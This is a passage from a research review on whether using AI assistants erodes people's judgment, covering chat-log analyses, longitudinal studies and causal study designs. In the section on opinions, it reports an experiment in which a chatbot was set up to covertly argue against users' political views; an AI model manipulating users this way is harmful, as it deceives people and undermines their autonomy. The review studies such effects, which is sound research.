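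Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users by how long ago they had signed up, using conversations from one week in February. People who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely to give an instruction and leave the rest to Claude. Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, or three to four points after adjusting for the task and other differences. People may learn to work with Claude as they gain experience, but this comparison can't show that any individual came to delegate less. It leaves out anyone who signed up and quit, and early adopters may have worked differently from the start, as Anthropic points out.

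### Early habits and the limits of WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) used it to study how habits form. The paper, which is by a different team from the offloading survey, analyzed about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024, and separated what people asked for from how they worded it.

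After about five conversations, regular users had settled on two to four ways of wording a request, but they kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two every three conversations. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

The "please" result may only show that polite people stay polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each user their own baseline in a statistical model, but whether someone wrote "please" early on is fixed for each user, so the model can't cleanly separate an early habit from a lasting trait. Wording also doesn't measure dependence, since a polite user may ask for either a hint or a full answer. But if people form delegation habits as quickly as wording habits, a study that begins in their second month will miss the change.

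WildChat is a poor guide to ordinary users. Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same analyses on it and found that its users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. Creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations among light WildChat users but only 3.5% among light Copilot users. In the full collection, 39% of conversations began with a long block of text shared by at least 100 conversations, which suggests that many came from automated programs.

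Individuals are also hard to follow in WildChat, which identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Someone who chats at home and at work may count as two users, and a family that shares a connection may count as one. If a teenager starts using the assistant a year after a parent, their combined log will look like one person changing. Most addresses also have little history. Of the 2.6 million users that Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, about 95% had a single conversation, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

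### Newer records that show a rise

Researchers can get longer records by asking people to download and donate their chat histories. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. They used a language model to find personal questions and to separate requests for a verdict or finished text from requests for help in thinking. For example, a user might ask what their fitness goals should be, or ask for ways to choose them.

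Among personal questions, the share that asked the assistant to supply the judgment, decision or text rose over the period (a correlation with time of 0.80). That share is a much closer measure of dependence than sentence length is.

The start of that trend rests on very little data. The first three-month period contains 82 messages from three people, and the last contains 23,714 messages from all 52. Such requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, but that trend could be due to chance. The 7.3% represents only six messages. The change in who was sending messages could therefore account for much of the rise. Cheng and colleagues also recruited people who regularly used AI for personal matters at the time of the study, which leaves out people who had tried it and stopped, and includes people who had recently started.

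The last two years of the record are more reliable, but the trends are mixed. In messages about work and learning, the odds that a user asked the assistant to make a decision rose by 35% a year, while the odds that they asked it to write something for them fell by 20% a year. In messages about relationships, requests for decisions did not detectably change. These figures pool everyone's messages, so a few heavy users could strongly influence them.

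*PRISM-X* (2026) surveyed the same people in November 2023 and September 2025, and found that the share using AI daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But when participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences.

### When the assistant or the task changes

Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about what to do next rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

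The rise in how often people followed ChatGPT's suggestions may not mean they became more deferential, because ChatGPT had also begun to make more suggestions. Suppose people always accept half of the suggestions they get, and ChatGPT goes from making one suggestion in 22% of conversations to making one in 98%. The share of conversations in which people follow a suggestion rises from 11% to 49%, although they are no more willing to accept one. The share of suggestions that people accept is a better measure, and it was about 43% over the whole period.

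In the same histories, users addressed ChatGPT as if it were a person in 20–30% of their messages throughout, while the share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language rose from about 30% to 60%.

A new model can also change how people behave. When 246 WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. Cheng and colleagues analyzed a separate study of 1,015 people and found that models biased toward a particular perspective led users to ask for more verdicts. These changes in behavior are real, but they may disappear with the next model. If a better model deserves more trust, checking it less can also be good judgment.

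Users' goals can also shift considerably over months, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026). In the chat histories of 36 American undergraduates, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found less activity during spring break, the summer and the December holidays. A researcher who compared July with October might mistake the rise in use at the start of term for growing dependence.

Changes to the product can have similar effects. Karnam and colleagues found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges but only 13.7% of others, so a better voice mode could make users seem more attached. Memory features could make users seem to think less. Someone who used to explain their budget and reasoning each time may now just write "which one?", because the assistant can recall the background from earlier conversations.

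Many people also use several assistants. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 software developers, who named the three most popular AI tools 94 times in total. It also analyzed two years of code-editor records from 800 other developers, half of whom used AI. These records include typing, deleting and pasting, so they show work that a chat log misses. The AI users wrote and deleted more code, though the surveyed developers had noticed little change apart from higher productivity.

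Researchers can only partly adjust for each of these causes. To adjust for changes in who uses the assistant, they can analyze subgroups separately, as *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends.

| Cause of a false trend | Adjustment | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Follow the same people, or compare people who joined at the same time | Does not show what newcomers did before they joined |
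| People who quit | Analyze those who stayed, and check how those who left differed at the start | Does not show what happened to those who left |
| Changing tasks | Compare similar tasks at the same time of year | Handing over new kinds of tasks may itself be a sign of dependence |
| Better models | Measure the assistant's error rate on similar tasks at each date | Does not show whether users knew it had improved |
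| Interface changes | Compare people who got a feature at different times | Cannot separate a feature from a new model released with it |
| Memory features | Compare people with memory on and off, and record what the assistant has stored | People who turn memory off may differ from others |
| Several assistants | Collect histories from all of them, or record activity on the person's devices | Misses shared accounts and devices nobody reported |

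### What stable habits could mean

Among Copilot users, the number of different purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last parts of their records. This could mean that people do not become more dependent as they keep using an assistant, since growing dependence would probably lead them to bring a wider range of tasks. However, the ChatGPT users in Karnam and colleagues' study, whose histories covered about two years on average, brought a wider range of subjects over time.

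The other reading is that people became dependent before the logs began or through use the logs didn't cover. ChatGPT had been available for more than a year by April 2024, so many people who were new to Copilot may have already formed habits with other assistants. The early differences between light and heavy users fit this reading, but they would also appear if heavy users had jobs in which an assistant is more useful.

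The Copilot data don't show which of these readings is right, but they make it unlikely that most users' habits changed dramatically within six months, at least in the broad features that Hicke and Tomlinson measured.

Someone's judgment could erode even if the way they use an assistant never changes. If a manager has an assistant write every difficult email from the first day, the logs will look the same every month, but the manager may gradually get worse at writing such emails for lack of practice.

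## What have studies lasting weeks or months found?

Researchers cannot detect a decline like this manager's from logs, so they have to go back to the same people and test them without the assistant. They have followed users of AI assistants for four weeks to 14 months, but most measured something other than unaided judgment, such as loneliness, political opinions or trouble controlling AI use. The few who tested people unaided found some declines, but none can confidently attribute them to AI.

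### Telling real news from fake

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) measured unaided judgment over a month. The study recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were fakes made with AI. Participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

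While people had the chatbot, their accuracy on the discussed items rose by 21 percentage points on average, and those who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Agreeing with the chatbot was nearly always the right choice because the researchers had already removed the six items it misclassified. So although the study measured how well people did alone, it did not measure whether they could catch the chatbot's mistakes.

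Sixty-seven people completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. Their unaided accuracy changed as follows:

| Unaided test | Change from week 0 to week 4 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot that day | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| Just after using the chatbot | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |

People took the test at the start of the later sessions after two weeks away from the chatbot. If they had lost skill, they should have done worse on that test too, but the drop there was smaller and could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues conclude that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the larger drop, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

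Ordinary tiredness would not be enough to explain the drop, however, because people also took a test just after using the chatbot in week 0, when they would have been tired too. A carryover effect could lower scores over the month only if it grew from one session to the next, perhaps because people became bored or got used to leaving the checking to the chatbot. The conversations provide slight evidence that people came to rely on the chatbot's checking, as a count of phrases such as "you're right" suggests that they agreed with it more often by week 4 (28.5%, up from 20.9%).

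The difference between the two tests is also uncertain. The drops differ by 8.5 points, but each estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the difference is roughly −3 to +20 points, so chance could account for all of it.

The design's largest gap is that everyone used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues spread 49 news items across the three sessions, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder to spot. Participants may also have lost interest by their third 40-minute session. If either happened, a group that judged the same items on the same dates without a chatbot would have declined too, and the researchers acknowledge that such a group would have helped. It would also have shown whether people improve at this task by practicing alone, and detecting forgone learning requires knowing that.

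Nearly all of the decline after chatbot use was on fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People may have become worse at telling the two apart, although harder fakes in the later sessions would produce the same pattern. If people had only become more willing to believe whatever they saw, they should have got more of the real items right.

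People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), while people it asked about their confidence tended to be worse (−0.42). However, guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the chatbot joined in. The questions may have taught people something that lasted between sessions, or people who were already better at spotting fakes may have had conversations that drew more of these questions. The researchers also compared many kinds of conversation, so a few sizable correlations would appear by chance.

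Rani and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had taught them to identify false information, and classed 18 of the 67 as having become more convinced over the month that it had. The group as a whole had not improved. The classification is shaky because the researchers use one participant's remarks as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

Participants spent at most two hours in these sessions over the month, and the chatbot took up only part of that time. Someone who asks an assistant about the news every morning gets far more exposure, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of daily use, even if the chatbot did cause the decline.

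### Essays with and without ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) describes a four-month study in which 54 people wrote essays while a headset recorded their brains' electrical activity. For three sessions, one group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it, and people from the no-tools group used it.

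The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain coordinate their activity. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in this group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. In the fourth session, ChatGPT users wrote without the tool, and some of their connectivity was still lower than that of people who had practiced without it. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

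Only the fourth session worked as a removal test, and 18 people attended it, about nine in each direction. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only very large differences (a *d* of about 1.4 or more). The people who came back may also have differed from those who didn't.

In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) welcomed the research but objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures. They argued for a more conservative interpretation.

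Even a solid finding about brain activity would need to be linked to performance. People do less of the mental work of writing while a machine writes their sentences. Lower connectivity afterwards might mean that they had lost some ability, were making less effort that day, or had learned to write with less effort. The quality of their unaided essays would be better evidence, but nine people are too few to measure a change in that either.

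### Mathematics students before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) had plenty of data but no direct record of who used AI. It compared word problems with graph problems on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Graph problems are harder to hand over to a chatbot because students must read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were using AI, results on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

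One analysis covered 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years. Over eleven quarters of that period, the time college students spent on word problems while learning fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and by 9% among middle school students, with no detectable fall among fifth graders.

Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether faster work meant that students had become more efficient. They examined a placement assessment that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses, which some students take under supervision and others at home. Response times on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems in the unsupervised assessments but did not change in the supervised ones. If students had become generally quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

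The researchers then examined whether students still knew the material. Students usually take the assessment once, practice on the platform and take it again. The software chooses most questions based on the student's earlier answers, which makes scores hard to compare, so the researchers used only the one question in 30 that it assigns independently of those answers.

| Setting | Answers analyzed | Change in odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems |
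|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6,698 | −25% |
| Unsupervised | 3,223 | +85% |

If students had originally answered 70% of the word problems correctly, these changes would bring them to about 64% under supervision and 81% without it. A college that relied on the unsupervised scores would have believed its students were improving.

Only the supervised result bears on unaided performance, and it is fairly weak, since the drop in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The retention data also begin only in mid-2020, so they cover little more than two years before ChatGPT, and those were pandemic years.

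Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI predicts both falling scores on supervised tests and rising scores on unsupervised ones. But the two changes may have different causes. Students who use AI during unsupervised tests would raise those scores regardless of whether their knowledge had changed. Supervised scores on word problems, which take more reading, could have fallen for another reason, such as weaker reading skills among students who had been in school during the pandemic. The researchers found no sign that supervised scores on the two kinds of problem were already diverging before ChatGPT, but with two years of data they could have detected only a fairly strong trend.

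The researchers also acknowledge that the data on study time and the data on retention come from different groups of students, so they cannot show that a particular student used AI while learning and later failed a question. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

If AI did cause the drop, recent students probably learned less than students a few years earlier, rather than losing skills they already had. Each quarter brings different students, most of whom are still learning or relearning the material, so the figures do not show that anyone lost a skill. The randomized experiment with Turkish high school students similarly found better practice scores and worse exam scores, which makes reduced learning a more plausible explanation.

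### Emotional dependence and whom people turn to

In one of the larger trials of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use, but did not test judgment.

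In the updated report, none of these assignments had a significant effect. Every group used a chatbot, so comparing the groups could not show whether daily conversations made everyone slightly more dependent.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day, but any use beyond that was their choice. A breakup in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not account for this, because the breakup came later. Heavy use may still have done harm, but the trial can't separate that from unhappy people using the chatbot more.

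*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whether people would choose to talk to AI, a human, both or neither about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

These overall changes have no comparison group, but the conversation topics do:

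| Assigned conversations | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. But the groups already differed at the start, at 31.6% and 20.2%, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap between groups of around 330 people. One possible explanation is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and those who disliked discussing their private lives with an AI may have been more likely to quit if assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but they could not know how the people who left would have changed.

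The researchers also asked about preferences at the end of a month of daily use, without a break first, so some of the change may be a carryover effect. In the same team's laboratory experiments, even a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience affected preferences. Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI wanted to talk to an AI about the next experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

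The result matters for judgment mainly because it shows how dependence could build up. Each good experience makes the next request more likely, and over time a person may get less practice at working out such problems alone or with friends. But the change in preference doesn't itself show a loss of judgment, because people who found the AI helpful may have had good reason to choose it again and may still be able to think a problem through alone.

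### Problematic use a year later

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed people for about 14 months. The participants came from a five-week experiment in 2024, the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. For at least ten minutes a day, 89 people talked to an assistant about matters such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. The first group became more attached to AI, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on it.

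In August 2025, 114 of the 149 answered another survey, which measured problematic use. This means use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life, for example by disturbing their sleep or leading them to hide it from others. Such problems were uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

The two original groups did not differ detectably on this or any other measure. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about *d* = 0.54 or more. Both groups had also been free to use AI however they liked for a year, which would tend to erase any effect of the original five weeks.

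People's reasons for using AI were more informative. Those who said in 2024 that they used it at all for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on problematic use a year later than those who did not. How often people used AI accounted for only a small part of the association between motives and problematic use, and using it to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for much more. This fits other evidence that hours of use are a poor measure of dependence.

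Suh and colleagues did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some people may already have been using AI problematically when they gave their reasons. The finding about managing feelings is weaker still, because it comes from the same survey as the outcome. The two questionnaires also overlap, since the problematic-use scale counts turning to AI when feeling helpless or anxious as a symptom.

As in the trial of daily conversations, the outcome does not measure judgment. Someone who stays up too late talking to an assistant may still evaluate its answers well, while someone who uses it only during office hours may have stopped evaluating them.

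### Opinions over eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group got a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another got an ordinary chatbot. The third got the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

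Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone could have produced the 0.034 shift, so the covert arguments may have had no effect.

The chatbot could make its arguments only when a user raised the subject, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with an assistant, so the small effect does not show that people saw through the arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into one.

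The same concern applies to removal tests in which researchers tell people to use an assistant for a particular task. In ordinary life, people may use it less for that task or ignore it. But a one-hour experiment also can't capture harm that builds up through daily use, so its estimate of harm could be too high or too low.

The trial measured people's opinions, which don't show how well they judge arguments. Someone may change their mind about a policy after carefully weighing a good argument, or keep an opinion because they never considered the alternative. To measure judgment, the researchers would have had to test whether people could tell strong arguments from weak ones on their own, and compare them with people who had no chatbot.

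People's opinions can also become more accurate without their judgment improving. Rani and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. That reduction is a benefit, but it does not show whether participants could recognize a new conspiracy theory by themselves.

### Dropouts, and what each study can show

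People drop out of long studies, which can hide harm. Suppose 100 people use an assistant for six months. Half of them lose 10 points on a test of unaided judgment and the other half lose nothing, so the average loss is 5 points. If 40 of those who declined drop out because they find the tests discouraging, the 60 who remain show an average loss of only 1.7 points. Comparing each person with their own earlier score doesn't help, because the people who dropped out have no later score. If the people who benefit least from an assistant are the first to quit, the average can instead overstate the loss.

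Suh and colleagues compared the 35 people who left the study with the 114 who stayed. Those who left were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Problematic use may therefore have been more common in the full group than among those who answered the survey. This is a guess, however, and those who left had not been more dependent on AI at the end of the original experiment.

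Two other year-long studies examined AI use at work. According to Suh and colleagues, Ehsan and colleagues followed cancer specialists for a year and found that immediate performance gains could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. Kobiella and colleagues went back to office workers after a year and found that they had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively. This selectivity may reflect good judgment about when to defer to AI, so people do not necessarily become more passive with long use.

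None of the studies in the table randomly assigned people to use or avoid an assistant for months and then tested a large group of them unaided. Barcaui compared students with and without ChatGPT but tested them only once. In a Norwegian trial that followed up the Polish colonoscopy study, Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors before and after a period of AI use but had no group that never used it.

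| Study | Duration | Comparison group | Outcome | People at start and in analysis | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 4 weeks, three sessions | None without AI | Unaided accuracy on real and fake news | 105; 67 analyzed | That unaided scores fell after chatbot use, but not why |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 4 months, up to four sessions | Search engine, or no tools | Brain activity, essays and recall | 54; 18 in last session | Differences while people write with ChatGPT, but little about lasting effects |
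| Rismanchian and colleagues | About five years of retention data | Graph problems, before and after ChatGPT | Supervised answers to word problems | Different students each quarter | A relative decline in what students know, possibly caused by AI |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics, all with a chatbot | Loneliness, time with others, emotional dependence, problematic use | 2,539; 981 analyzed | Whether voice or topic matters, but not whether chatbot use does |
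| Shi and colleagues | Same trial | Non-personal conversations | Preferred partner for personal issues | Same people | That personal conversations probably raise the preference for AI |
| Suh and colleagues | About 14 months | People who had used AI as usual for five weeks | Self-reported problematic use | 149; 114 analyzed | Which motives go with later problems, but not their cause |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | Ordinary chatbot | Opinion on an economic policy | 3,160 assigned | The effect of covert persuasion on opinion, but not the effect of chatbot use on judgment |

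## Which study designs could show that AI use caused harm?

To detect erosion, a randomized trial must test people without the model after they have used it. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, registered a trial in which 300 people would do cognitive tasks with a language model and 300 others would do the same tasks alone. The plan lists no later test without the model, so the trial can measure how much the model helps people while they have it, but not how using it affects their own abilities.

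To show harm, researchers need an unaided test after months of use and a good estimate of how the same people would have scored if they had not used the assistant during those months. Study designs differ in how they get that estimate, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

### Random access and encouragement

The most direct design randomly assigns some people to use an assistant for several months and others to do without it, then tests everyone unaided. It assumes that chance made the groups alike and that they stay alike. Some people assigned the assistant will ignore it, and some of the others will use one anyway.

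Leaving out people who don't follow their instructions would undo the randomization, because they may differ from people who do. Researchers therefore compare everyone by assigned group, whatever each person did. This measures the effect of the assignment, which is usually smaller than the effect of using the assistant.

Suppose the group with the assistant averages 64 on the final test and the group without it averages 66. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second used an assistant, the estimated effect of use is

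(64 − 66) / (0.90 − 0.40) = −4 points

This estimate applies only to compliers, meaning people who use the assistant when assigned to it and abstain when asked to. It leaves out people who would use the assistant regardless, who may be the most dependent. The same calculation works if researchers only encourage use or abstention, for example by giving a random half of participants a free subscription or paying them for days without AI.

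*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of both access and use from a four-week trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The company gave 2,895 customer service agents an assistant that suggested replies, while 3,045 others worked without it. Agents with access used its suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Using the suggestions in every chat instead of none would raise it by an estimated 0.184 points.

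Comparing frequent users with other agents would have made the frequent users look worse at the job even if the assistant had no effect. Agents whose earlier ratings put them in the bottom fifth used the assistant about twice as much as those in the top fifth (39.3% against 18.3%).

The estimate for compliers requires that access increases some people's use of the assistant, reduces no one's, and affects results only through use. Ni and colleagues checked the last condition by looking at agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no detectable change in their results. This condition would be harder to meet in a study of judgment, because people paid to give up an assistant may read more, ask colleagues for advice, or take the tests more seriously because they can guess what the researchers expect. Any of these would raise their scores, and the calculation would count the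 difference as harm from AI.

People willing to go without AI are also getting harder to find. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it studied the productivity of experienced software developers. Its 57 participants listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30–50% of developers said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity.

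If the most dependent users never join a study of judgment, the comparison is still fair but doesn't cover them. But if they join and then quit on learning that they must abstain from AI, the abstaining group keeps mainly lighter users. Those users may have had better judgment to begin with, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

METR suggests shorter experiments with higher pay, but a short experiment can't detect slow erosion. It may be easier to ask people to give up the assistant for one kind of task, such as assessing job applications, and let them keep it for everything else.

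A trial that begins now would also recruit many volunteers who have used assistants for years. Asking some of them to stop would test whether judgment recovers after people stop, not whether it declined after they started. If earlier use had caused a permanent loss, those who stopped and those who continued would do equally badly, and the trial would find no effect. Recruiting people who have not yet used an assistant for the work in question would be more informative.

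### Changing how the assistant answers

Researchers can let everyone keep the assistant and randomly vary how it answers, so they don't have to find people willing to go without it. One group might get solutions, another might get hints, and a third might see the assistant's view only after giving their own. Fan proposes comparing versions of the same model that give answers, give hints, comment on the user's attempt, or only evaluate it.

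She would include both beginners and experts, because leaving more of the thinking to beginners does not always help them. She describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect.

This design assumes that people use only the version they receive. Someone who gets only hints can open a competing assistant and ask for the answer, which would shrink any difference between the groups. People also decide how to use each version, such as by clicking through hints without thinking, so the experiment measures the effect of the version, not the effect of thinking for oneself. Fan suggests studying the effect of thinking for oneself by varying the instructions within a single version, for instance by asking a random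 half of users to explain their plan first.

Prompts to reflect may also lose their effect. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) suggests that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond without thinking. They may also come to reflect only when prompted, and so lack the habit of reflecting when the AI is unavailable. Most studies of such prompts last a single session, which is too short to detect either problem. The final test should therefore come after months of use, with both the assistant and the prompts removed.

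A bigger limitation is that nobody in the study goes without AI. If every version lowered its users' scores by 8 points, the groups would score the same and the researchers would find no harm. A gap between versions is also ambiguous, as *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) illustrates. In this experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group practiced with full AI help, another with reduced help and a third with none. Everyone then diagnosed further cases alone, and the groups' accuracy was 87.7%, 82.4% and 77.8%, respectively. Without the third group, a researcher might have concluded that reduced help harmed people, although both AI groups did better than the group that practiced without AI.

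### Staggered rollouts

An organization that plans to give everyone an assistant can still create a comparison group by starting some teams later than others. The table shows invented scores on a test taken without the assistant. Team A gets the assistant just after the January test, and Team B gets it just after the April test.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 | 57 | 56 |
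| Team B | 60 | 62 | 59 |

Between January and April, Team A's score fell by 3 points while Team B's rose by 2. The estimated effect of three months of use is therefore −5 points, of which 3 are erosion and 2 are forgone learning.

The calculation assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That might not be true if managers start with the keenest team or the one struggling most. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend randomizing the order in which teams get the assistant, which makes this a stepped-wedge design. They would randomize neighboring teams as a group, so that colleagues who have the assistant are less likely to influence those who don't.

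Researchers also have to control for calendar time, since more teams have the assistant each month. If scores fell every winter because staff were busier, a simple comparison of months with and without the assistant could make the seasonal drop look like an effect of the assistant. The colonoscopy study in Poland had this weakness, because its periods with and without exposure to AI fell at different times of year. Comparing teams that have the assistant with teams that don't on the same date avoids this problem.

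Teams that already have the assistant make a poor comparison group because their judgment may still be changing. Between April and July, Team A, which already had the assistant, fell by 1 point, and Team B fell by 3. Comparing the two gives an effect of −2, but Team B would have risen by 2 points without the assistant, so the true effect was −5. Team B should instead be compared with teams still waiting for the assistant. Once the last team starts, no such teams remain, and the study can't measure later effects. Detecting an effect that takes a year to appear therefore requires some teams to wait at least a year.

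Companies have already staggered the introduction of AI for other purposes. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used data from 5,172 customer support agents to study the staggered introduction of an AI assistant, and found that access increased the issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org released in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia.

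The Change.org comparison is weaker than a randomized rollout because anything else that affected Australian petitions during those weeks could distort it. The researchers knew who had access but could not reliably tell who had used the tool, though they estimated that AI wrote over half of the petitions by people with access. For little extra cost, a company could add tests taken without AI to rollouts like these to measure what happens to users' own abilities.

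### Bans, outages and price changes

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control changes who can use an assistant. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Italian software developers lost ChatGPT on a date they had not chosen, while developers in nearby countries kept it. Two research teams compared how the two groups' activity changed on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Both teams had to assume that, without the ban, activity would have changed in the same way in all the countries.

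The results depended heavily on what the researchers counted and for how long. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers with a listed employer or other organization released about 50% less software in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Their total activity did not detectably change. A new version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), analyzed over 36,000 developers and four working days on each side of the ban. It found no overall change in output, but less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

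*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole four-week ban and 88,022 developers, and found 6.4% less coding activity. It also found that the use of new programming languages, which it calls skill acquisition, dropped by 8.4%. But developers can have ChatGPT write code in languages they barely know, so during the ban they may have put off projects they couldn't do alone. The drop may therefore have had nothing to do with how much they were learning.

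None of these figures measures lost judgment. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the initial drop in releases mainly to the time people needed to find a way around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country, rose after the ban began. Developers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, so many never worked without AI.

Even if nobody could get around a ban, its effects would mostly show how useful the assistant was, because people can produce less without a tool even when their skills are intact. To find erosion, researchers would have to show that former users now do worse than similar people who never used ChatGPT. Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its release, so users' skills had little time to fade. GitHub's activity counts also don't measure how well developers could judge whether code was correct.

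Outages are shorter still, and they may not happen at random. Gan and Gan point out that system changes and difficult tasks can cause both an outage and poor work. Outages are more informative when researchers know how people performed before they had AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had this baseline and found that support agents remained more productive than before they had AI, even during outages. This is evidence that the agents learned from the assistant, although some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience over the same months.

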